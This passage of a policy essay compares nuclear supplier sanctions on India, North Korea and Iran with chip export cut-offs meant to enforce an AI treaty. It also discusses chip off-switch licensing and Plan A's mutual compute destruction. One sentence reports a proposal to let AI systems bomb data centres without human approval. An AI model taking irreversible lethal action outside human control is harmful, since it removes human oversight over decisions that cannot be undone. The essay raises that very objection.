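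| Pace of the technology | Designs from 1945 still work | New chips every year or two |

### The suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, after India's nuclear test, when seven exporting states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London to discuss what they should refuse to sell. It published its first guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members. The members decide by consensus and apply the guidelines under their own laws, as CoCom's members did.

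The group supplements the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Belfield points out that Article III restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The suppliers' guidelines are separate from the treaty, so they would not lapse if it did.

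The number of manufacturers matters because a buyer needs only one that is willing to sell. If each manufacturer has a 90 percent chance of refusing and decides independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 90 percent for a monopolist such as ASML, 53 percent for an item with six makers, and 0.2 percent for an item with 59. Makers in the same country obey the same government, so the real difference is smaller, but it still strongly favours a chip cut-off. Chip production is also easier to watch, because fewer than 20 factories can make AI chips, by Scher and Thiergart's count.

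The chip suppliers also have a political advantage. Belfield notes that the five main supplier states are all allies, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group has always included the Soviet Union or its successor, Russia, and has included China since 2004. Any member of the nuclear group can hold up a decision.

Nuclear suppliers have had less trouble with leakage of the most important material. Nobody is known to have smuggled enough fissile material for a bomb, while smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China. States guard weapons-grade uranium and rarely sell it, but AI chips are commercial products. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an AI chip. That is a small category for officials to control, but it still amounts to millions of processors.

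In the worst nuclear leak, a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuges and their designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea, starting in the 1980s. Iran and North Korea learned to build their own centrifuges, so a few samples and drawings did lasting damage. Chinese engineers, by contrast, have had ASML's chipmaking machines to study for many years and still can't match the best of them. A smuggled AI chip is useful to its buyer, but it doesn't give the buyer a way to make more.

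### Why a warhead survives a supply cut

The fissile material in a warhead hardly decays over a human lifetime. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of about 700 million years. Radiation slowly damages the metal, but a 2006 review for the US government concluded that the plutonium cores in most American warheads should last at least a century.

Some other parts need replacing. Many advanced warheads use tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the yield. About 5.5 percent of it decays each year, so only 57 percent is left after ten years. But a state with its own reactor can make more tritium, and a simple fission bomb doesn't need any. Explosives and electronics also age, though the violator can usually make these at home or buy ordinary versions.

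A stock of enriched uranium also preserves most of the work that went into it. In June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. Producing a kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 190 units if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Producing it from 60 percent uranium takes just over two units if the waste contains 20 percent. About 99 percent of the work is already done, and a ban on centrifuge parts would come too late to prevent that work.

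A nuclear state also does not have to keep pace with its rivals' technology. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, and a few dozen warheads may be enough to deter an attack even by a country with thousands. The suppliers therefore lose most of their influence once the state has built its first weapons.

### How far trained models resemble warheads

A trained model consists of its weights, which do not decay. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up about 700 gigabytes, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive. No supplier can take the weights back, and a state that hides copies in many places can recover from the loss of any one.

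Governments can restrict foreign access to weights. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes how an American framework of January 2025 placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The US government later withdrew the framework but kept the underlying legal authority. A later letter required a licence to export or transfer Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world. Such controls could stop a treaty violator from buying a rival's model but do not affect a model it trained itself.

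The main difference from a warhead is that a model needs chips to run. The violator will probably have some, because it needed them for training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, or word fragment, in the data, while running the model takes about two per active weight for each token it produces. The chips that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in two months could therefore produce up to 45 trillion tokens in the next two.

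DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly that much data with about 2,000 chips in just under two months. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the theoretical rate, the cluster would produce about 870,000 tokens a second, enough to run 17,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. If the chip supply were cut off after training, the violator would still have thousands of copies in use.

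A rival that kept buying chips would soon have better models and run more copies of them. GPT-4's weights haven't changed since OpenAI finished training them in 2022, but the model has long since fallen behind. An old model helps its owner much less if everyone else has a better one, whereas an old warhead still deters because its target has no reliable defence against it.

An AI model could give the violator a decisive strategic advantage before the model became outdated. Even a less powerful model could reduce the effect of the cut-off by helping engineers find more efficient algorithms or design better chipmaking machines, whereas a warhead doesn't help its owner build centrifuges.

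### India after 1974

India never joined the NPT, but its suppliers believed it had broken promises attached to particular sales. Canada had provided the CIRUS research reactor, and the United States the heavy water it needed to run. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards as lax. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in a nuclear test in May 1974.

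According to Firstpost, American officials warned India in November 1970, more than three years before the test, that using the plutonium even for a "peaceful" nuclear explosive would be incompatible with the supply agreements. Indian officials answered that they did not intend to develop weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. India then called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, which gave suppliers who wanted to keep trading an excuse to do so.

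Canada suspended its nuclear assistance within days of India's 1974 test and ended it in 1976. The United States had agreed to fuel two power reactors at Tarapur until 1993, and it kept sending uranium after the test. In 1978 Congress made such exports conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. India refused the inspections, but President Carter still approved another shipment in 1980. France took over the supply in the early 1980s with Washington's agreement, and China and Russia later provided fuel too.

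The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not generally require buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection until 1992, 18 years after India's nuclear test. Russia still sold India more fuel for its Tarapur reactors in 2001, over the objections of most other members.

The cut-off damaged India's civilian nuclear industry more than its weapons programme. Canadian engineers left a power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished, and India did not bring it into operation until 1981. Indian engineers then built more than a dozen reactors based on the Canadian design, as well as a larger research reactor that made plutonium for weapons. India tested five more devices in 1998. By 2008 its power stations were so short of uranium that they ran at around half capacity.

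A weapons programme needs very little of a country's uranium. One of India's standard power reactors uses about 40 tonnes a year at full operation. In a reactor run to make weapons material, the same amount could yield enough plutonium for about seven bombs. A government short of uranium can therefore supply its weapons programme first, so that nearly all of the shortage falls on power stations. A government short of chips would gain less by putting its AI programme first, because training and running leading models already uses a large share of the best chips.

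The penalty ended because the United States wanted better relations with India, partly to counterbalance China, and American companies hoped to sell reactors there. In 2006, the Bush administration proposed changing American law to allow full nuclear cooperation (National Security Archive, 2006). The suppliers' group exempted India from its inspection rule in September 2008. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors but kept its weapons and the other eight reactors closed to inspection.

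The restrictions on India lasted 34 years, far longer than any plausible AI race, although several suppliers sold to India anyway. They made nuclear power scarcer and more expensive there but did not stop India from building nuclear weapons. India's exemption also gave other states reason to think that a sufficiently valuable partner could keep its gains and still get its supplies back.

### North Korea's withdrawal in 2003

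North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and announced its immediate withdrawal on 10 January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had already served all but one day of that in 1993, when it announced that it would leave and then suspended the decision.

North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, after a separate agreement had broken down. In 1994 it had promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. In October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the consortium supplying the oil stopped deliveries after November. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December.

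Losing the oil and the promised reactors hurt North Korea's economy, which was very short of energy, but the bomb programme did not depend on them. The programme had domestic uranium, a small reactor based on a British design from the 1950s, and about 8,000 spent fuel rods that inspectors had kept under seal since 1994. The rods held enough plutonium for about five bombs, and North Korea began to extract it within months. A treaty that lets a party keep a frozen stock gives it a head start when it withdraws, and the same would apply to chips in declared data centres.

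The IAEA referred North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but China and Russia opposed sanctions. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, 45 months after North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and five days after its first nuclear test.

After that the suppliers held together unusually well. China and Russia voted for each new round of sanctions until the end of 2017, and North Korea's recorded exports fell by 86 percent in 2018. The sanctions gave the United States something to bargain with. At a 2019 summit in Hanoi, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex in exchange for relief from most of them. But North Korea had already tested six nuclear devices, and Kim would not give up the whole programme. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the country had about 50 warheads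 in 2025.

The sanctions on North Korea are still in force, but their enforcement has weakened. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on violations, ending 14 years of monitoring. Russia was by then a customer of North Korea, which it was supposed to be helping to isolate, and Britain accuses it of having used North Korean missiles in Ukraine.

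### Iran and the sanctions that came back

Iran is the closest example of a penalty that continues after a treaty collapses, because the negotiators of its nuclear deal planned for one. Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

The full text of Security Council resolution 2231, in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), explains how sanctions could return:

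1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the relief from sanctions.
3. If it does not adopt one, the earlier sanctions apply again.

Permanent members of the Security Council can normally veto sanctions, but under this procedure, known as snapback, they could veto only the continuation of sanctions relief. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

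The procedure had drawbacks. Iran stated in advance that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal, so using the penalty could end whatever remained of the agreement. The restored sanctions also did not apply to contracts that companies had signed earlier, provided the work was permitted under both the deal and the old resolutions. The whole arrangement was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption.

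Only participants had the right to trigger the procedure. The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most of the Council rejected the attempt. Iran's Mission to the UN still cites that rejection to argue that the later European attempt was also invalid. The procedure remained available because Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal. In an AI treaty, a supplier state that withdrew in response to a breach might lose its best legal tool against the violator.

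The three European governments triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Nine votes were needed. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the option to restore them would have expired. Their return cancelled the expiry date, so they have no fixed end. Iran Watch (2025) reproduces an American statement that the restored resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and work on heavy water.

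The penalty thus outlasted the agreement in law, but the suppliers disagreed about whether it still applied. Russia and China maintain that snapback was invalid and that the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes their failed attempt in March 2026 to stop the Council from meeting on the subject, which was defeated by 11 votes to two.

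Russia and China have had more success in obstructing enforcement. The National reports that the committee responsible for the sanctions has no chair and cannot work, and that in September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate. Resolution 2231 made the return of sanctions impossible to veto, but the bodies that oversee the sanctions still depended on the Council's ordinary procedures.

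It is hard to tell whether snapback changed Iran's programme, because Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites three months earlier. Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors after those strikes, and another war began in February 2026. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 by 23 votes to three, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely, since Russia and China opposed the referral.

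There is no sign so far that the returned sanctions have made Iran more cooperative. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by mid-November the IAEA still could not account for the 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. By the IAEA's usual yardstick, that much uranium would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Iran has not left the NPT, although its Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, called in November for a debate on leaving. A Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted in Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* said nobody had informed the ministry of any decision to withdraw.

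The earlier round of sanctions did more. From December 2006 the Security Council banned sales of enrichment equipment to Iran, but the number of installed centrifuges still grew from a few hundred to about 19,000. Later American and European measures against Iran's oil exports and banks caused much wider economic damage. In the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges and 98 percent of its enriched uranium. General economic pressure and a credible offer of relief together produced these concessions, though only after nine years.

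### What carries over to chips

The nuclear programmes in these cases were small enough to run on domestic supplies once their engineers had mastered the basic technology, but leading AI programmes keep getting larger. Belfield expects that a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. China now has only a small fraction of that many chips. North Korea, by contrast, never had to match the size of the American arsenal to get what it wanted from its own.

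A chip cut-off would therefore take more from a violator than any nuclear supplier took from India or North Korea, and fewer governments would need to agree to it. However, it would have much less time to work. The UN took almost four years to impose broad sanctions on North Korea, and its sanctions on Iran took nine years to produce a deal. Both periods are far longer than Gan's response window.

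The nuclear suppliers were also acting under a treaty that still functioned. When North Korea withdrew from the NPT, the other parties stayed and still wanted to discourage anyone else from leaving. If an AI treaty collapsed for everyone, the suppliers would lose that reason to keep punishing the violator, and rivalry would be their only remaining motive. In Iran's case, the parties that imposed the penalty were those that had stayed in the nuclear deal longest.

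Chip sanctions would also put far more trade at stake. At $80 a pound, a year's uranium for all the world's power reactors costs around $14 billion. ASML and the three largest American toolmakers earned more than twice that from China alone in 2025. The nuclear industry also sells reactors and enrichment services, but it gave up only small customers when it cut off India, North Korea and Iran. The suppliers eventually exempted India, the most attractive of the three as a future market and an ally. China is already one of the chip industry's largest customers, so companies would start asking for exemptions as soon as a cut-off began.

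## Treaty terms that could make the penalty last

Drafters could plan for an AI treaty's collapse by deciding which rules outlast the treaty, who has to act on a breach, and how much hardware a violator can hold when the breach happens.

### Supply rules that survive termination

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, ending a treaty releases its parties from any duty to keep performing it, "unless the treaty otherwise provides". So a promise not to sell chips to a violator would, by default, end with the treaty that contained it. A survival clause keeps chosen obligations in force after the rest have ended.

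Article 60 also lets the parties end only part of the treaty. After a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose, the other party to a bilateral treaty can terminate or suspend it "in whole or in part". That party could drop its own limits on AI development and keep the trade rules. If the treaty has many parties, the others can agree unanimously to terminate it only between themselves and the violator. Any one of them can also suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, a rule written with disarmament in mind. The convention normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. That would take up a quarter to almost half of Gan's response window of roughly seven to 12 months, so an AI treaty should set a faster procedure.

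Survival clauses already exist in other fields. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a member leaves. Italy left in January 2016, and the British oil company Rockhopper brought a claim the following year over a drilling permit Italy had refused. A tribunal awarded it €190 million in 2022, although another panel annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the clause. American nuclear law is a closer model. Since 1978 it has required most foreign buyers of American reactors and fuel to accept safeguards for as long as they hold the goods, even if the supply agreement ends.

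The Energy Charter clause has force because investors can sue under it. Nobody would have a similar claim if the Netherlands resumed sales to a violator. A survival clause on chips would therefore mainly stop exporters from arguing that the treaty's end had freed them to sell. To do more, it would have to let the suppliers act against one another, for example by withholding parts from any supplier that resumed sales.

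The suppliers could also put the rule in a separate agreement, which would not end when the AI treaty did. Belfield describes one such agreement, the Secure Chips Agreement. An International AI Agency would set standards and carry out inspections, and the suppliers would refuse to sell large quantities of leading chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The agency and the agreement are modeled on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments created about a decade apart. The agreement would begin with a registry of leading chips, which could start with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Random audits and security features on the chips would come next, and sales would depend on compliance only after that. A state that returned to compliance could buy again, so a violator would have a reason to stop.

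Belfield expects the suppliers to keep cooperating partly because none of them would tolerate a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated. This motive depends on the suppliers still regulating AI themselves. After a collapse, the United States would probably be racing to develop AI, and its own companies would fail the standard used to exclude the violator. The agreement would work better if it named the breach as the reason for refusing to sell chips, because that reason would still apply after the suppliers dropped their own limits.

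Taiwan is another difficulty, because few governments recognise it as a state and China would object strongly to any treaty Taiwan signed. The supplier governments could instead adopt matching national rules, as CoCom's members did, but each could then change its rules without the others' agreement.

### Automatic penalties

A survival clause still leaves each government to decide whether to act. Governments could make that decision in advance by passing laws that cancel export licences as soon as there is a finding of breach and require a new vote to restore them. Iran's snapback similarly made sanctions the default, and the MATCH Act would stop a president from lifting controls alone.

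The United States has used automatic penalties against nuclear tests. A 1994 law required sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device. President Clinton imposed them on India in May 1998, two days after its first tests that month, and on Pakistan two days after it also tested. The UN, which had no such rule, took almost four years to impose broad sanctions on North Korea.

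The sanctions on India and Pakistan started quickly but did not last. In July 1998 Congress exempted food exports, in time for American farmers to compete for a Pakistani wheat order. In October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year. President Bush lifted what remained in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A legislature can always repeal its own penalty, so a law that cuts off chip supplies automatically is much more likely to hold for the first months than for later years.

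An automatic penalty also puts pressure on whoever decides whether a country has broken the treaty. From 1985, American law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this while Pakistan was helping to fight Soviet forces in Afghanistan, despite growing evidence of its weapons programme. Bush stopped in October 1990, the year after the Soviet army left. A supplier state that wanted to keep selling chips could similarly avoid declaring a violation, while a rival that wanted to cripple a competitor could declare one on weak evidence.

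The MIRI draft leaves the decision to a council in which the accused state can apparently block it. It might be better for several supplier states to appoint a technical panel with a fixed deadline. If the panel found a violation, the chip cut-off would follow unless a majority of those states voted against it.

Even an honest panel could be wrong. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while experts, who often disagree, would have to judge whether a step in AI was dangerous. Suppose that in any year a party has a 2 percent chance of cheating, and that inspectors catch 90 percent of cheats but wrongly accuse 5 percent of honest parties. In 1,000 yearly inspections, they would report 67 breaches, 49 of them false. Requiring a second, independent inspection with the same error rates to confirm each breach would leave about 16 true findings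 and between two and three false ones, but inspectors would then catch only 81 percent of cheats.

False findings of cheating also weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to comply if it could be penalized anyway. If *p* is the chance that a cheating state suffers the penalty, *f* the chance that an honest one does, and *L* the loss, then cheating adds only (*p* − *f*) × *L* to a state's expected losses. With a false-finding rate of 5 percent a year, an honest state has about a 40 percent chance of at least one wrongful cut-off in ten years. If two independent inspections, each with that error rate, must both find a violation, the chance falls to about 2.5 percent.

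Suppliers can limit the damage from a mistake because they can resume sales. They could hold back shipments after the first finding and impose the full cut-off, including servicing, only after the second. An honest state wrongly accused in the first finding would lose a few months of deliveries.

### Limits on what a violator holds

In the earlier example, a state had 3 million chips after three years in a treaty, 2.4 million more than if it had never signed. If the state had rented those extra chips in other countries, a cut-off would have taken away 80 percent of its computing power in a day. The baseline problem would remain, but the state would not have gained from signing.

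*The Closing Window* recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them remote access instead, mainly to keep the hardware in a few places that inspectors can watch. This would also make a cut-off faster. It would suit small importers better than China, whose government has rejected chips it could have owned outright.

A treaty could also cap the number of chips each party owns and release new ones in instalments, each after a clean inspection. This would stop a state from ordering several years' supply just before a breach. It would do less to limit deliveries between the breach and its discovery. In Gan's model, inspectors take an average of 18 months to find a hidden programme. If suppliers shipped 250,000 chips every three months, the violator would receive another 1.5 million in that time. The cap would also have to cover high-bandwidth memory and spare parts,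 or the violator could hoard those and build or repair chips later.

Caps work only if inspectors can count the chips each state already has. Governments that expect a treaty may stockpile before it begins, and *The Closing Window* warns that they may refuse to open military data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and other companies would help trace the rest. Gaining a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5 percent would supposedly take more than a decade. The estimate looks optimistic for China because, by ChinaTalk's count, about a quarter of the computing power there comes from smuggled chips, and sales records would not show where those ended up.

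### Control over chips after delivery

Licences that expire are the simplest way to keep some control over what a buyer already has. At the end of 2025 the United States switched Samsung and SK Hynix from standing permission to annual licences for bringing American tools into their Chinese factories. A government can simply let an annual licence lapse, but to withdraw a permanent one it has to make a decision that exporters will fight. A legal licence covers only what the buyer still needs from abroad, however, so it can't stop a chip that is already running.

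A technical licence could. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each new AI chip. Each circuit controls an essential part of the chip and works as follows:

1. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser.
2. The authoriser returns a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number.
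3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part and the chip fails.

The authoriser can disable a chip by no longer issuing licences for it, without sending an "off" signal that might never reach a hidden, disconnected building. A licence might last for days, so that a network failure would not stop legitimate work. Petrie estimates that even 10,000 of the circuits that check these licences would use only about 0.5 percent of the transistors in an H100.

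If the circuits withstood tampering, a cut-off would stop the violator's existing chips within days, even those that might otherwise have lasted seven years. Renting would also allow this, but it would require moving the hardware abroad.

It would work only for chips made with the circuits inside. If a state doubled its computing power every year by buying such chips, the chips it started with would provide an eighth of its computing power after three years. But about half of the computing power on Chinese territory comes from chips designed in China, which no foreign supplier could switch off. Petrie also designed the system mainly to resist a private group with around $1 billion, and treats a state openly trying to unlock its chips as a more ambitious case.

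Petrie leaves open who would issue the licences, which may be the hardest political question. If the United States alone issued them, it could stop another country's AI industry in any dispute. The five supplier states could share this power by requiring three of them to sign each licence. No single government could then shut the chips down, but any three could by refusing to sign.

China would probably refuse to buy chips on these terms. In July 2025, while Congress was considering a bill to require tracking in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches. Beijing might accept a kill switch if it had one for American chips too.

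### Plan A's mutual compute destruction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, describes Plan A in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States and China would each need regular codes from the other to keep their new chips working. In case someone found a way round the codes, the United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, so that each could seize the other's if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips first, and that this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at Virginia.

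Host countries might object. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there. Kokotajlo answers that some other country would accept in return for money and influence.

In the extracts published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the purpose of the penalty is to return both sides to roughly where they stood before the deal. In Iklé's terms this is restoration, although the economic damage would make it far more painful than an ordinary return to racing.

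Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, explains why Plan A needs such an extreme measure. The plan would pause progress in AI software while computing power grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Halting deliveries could not affect a race that short, so the measure would have to disable chips already in use.

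Davidson doubts that a government would destroy a cheating country's data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. The threat of retaliation stops each side from attacking in nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage the attack that is meant to punish the cheat.

China would also fall further behind by punishing the United States. Each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", safe from destruction, in proportion to what it had before the deal. Davidson gives the following shares for 2040.

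| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing power | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The destruction would take the United States from having less than twice as much computing power as China to having ten times as much. The United States could also copy its models and algorithms to safety before China acted. Punishing China would improve the United States' relative position, so its threat is more believable than China's.

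Chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed along with data centres, because a violator with working factories and billions of robots could soon rebuild. Davidson thinks the factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy by then. Nvidia's success in lobbying against export controls suggests how hard companies would resist.

80,000 Hours' interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised a similar objection with Kokotajlo and asked how large the economic loss would be. He said it would be significant at first and then grow. He had argued earlier that this growth helps the deal, because each year both countries have more to lose from a breakdown. He also wants the destruction to be costly enough that governments use it only as a last resort. This only partly answers Davidson, because the growing loss gives a state more reason to comply if it expects punishment but also gives the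 other side more reason not to punish.

In a reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the plan's authors argues more modestly that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none. The essay's author answers that a government might trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons. China might do so if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but bombing based on a false finding could not be undone. Davidson also proposes leaving less to destroy by not building data centres and chip factories during the slowdown and letting software advance gradually instead. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and Davidson accepts that gains from extra computing power are probably safer.

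### Whether suppliers would shrink from a cut-off too

Davidson's objection applies to any penalty that hurts the state imposing it, but less strongly to a supply cut-off. American companies that stopped selling AI chips to China would have other customers for them in a renewed race, and the United States would widen its lead without sacrificing its own data centres. It could also start with a few products and add others later, which is impossible with bombs.

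The objection is stronger for the allies. The Netherlands would lose part of ASML's sales and risk Chinese retaliation without gaining a lead in AI. It would also have to keep accepting those losses every year the cut-off lasted, whereas destroying a data centre requires the will to act only once.

A treaty could reduce this difference by sharing the cost. ASML and the three largest American toolmakers had roughly $30 billion in revenue from China in 2025. If about a third of that was operating profit, replacing it after a complete halt would take a fund of around $10 billion a year. The United States would gain the most from the cut-off and could reasonably pay the largest share. Compensation would weaken the toolmakers' case for an early return to the Chinese market, though it would not protect carmakers from a shortage of rare earths.

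### Keeping chip production concentrated

All of these terms assume that a few governments still control chip production when the breach occurs. *The Closing Window* calls this concentration an asset that governments should preserve. It recommends export controls on chipmaking machines and, at a minimum, selling them only to places likely to accept future inspections. Acting early matters because a state with a working chip industry is unlikely to give it up.

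Belfield thinks the chip supply chain will stay concentrated for the foreseeable future, since it took decades and trillions of dollars to build. But governments are paying to have chips made in more places. The European Union wants to produce a fifth of the world's chips by 2030, and in 2021 India approved about $10 billion in subsidies for a chip industry. One reason is the danger of depending on Taiwan, where a war or an earthquake could stop most of the world's production of AI processors. The suppliers could reduce that danger without losing control of the supply chain by building more factories in one another's countries, as TSMC has done in Arizona and Japan.

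States outside the group would have to buy chips at the suppliers' prices and follow rules they had little part in writing, even if they never broke a treaty. Belfield compares the likely resentment to complaints that the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world unfairly, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might object. Plan A offers other countries data centres and a share of the wealth from AI, but Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

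A guaranteed supply would make the bargain fairer. The IAEA owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, so that a country in good standing can buy reactor fuel if its usual supplier fails to deliver. The reserve gives such countries less reason to build enrichment plants. A stockpile of chips would go out of date, so the equivalent for AI would probably be a reserved share of computing power in data centres that no single supplier could close. Without such a guarantee, states outside the group would have the same reason as China to build their own chip industries.
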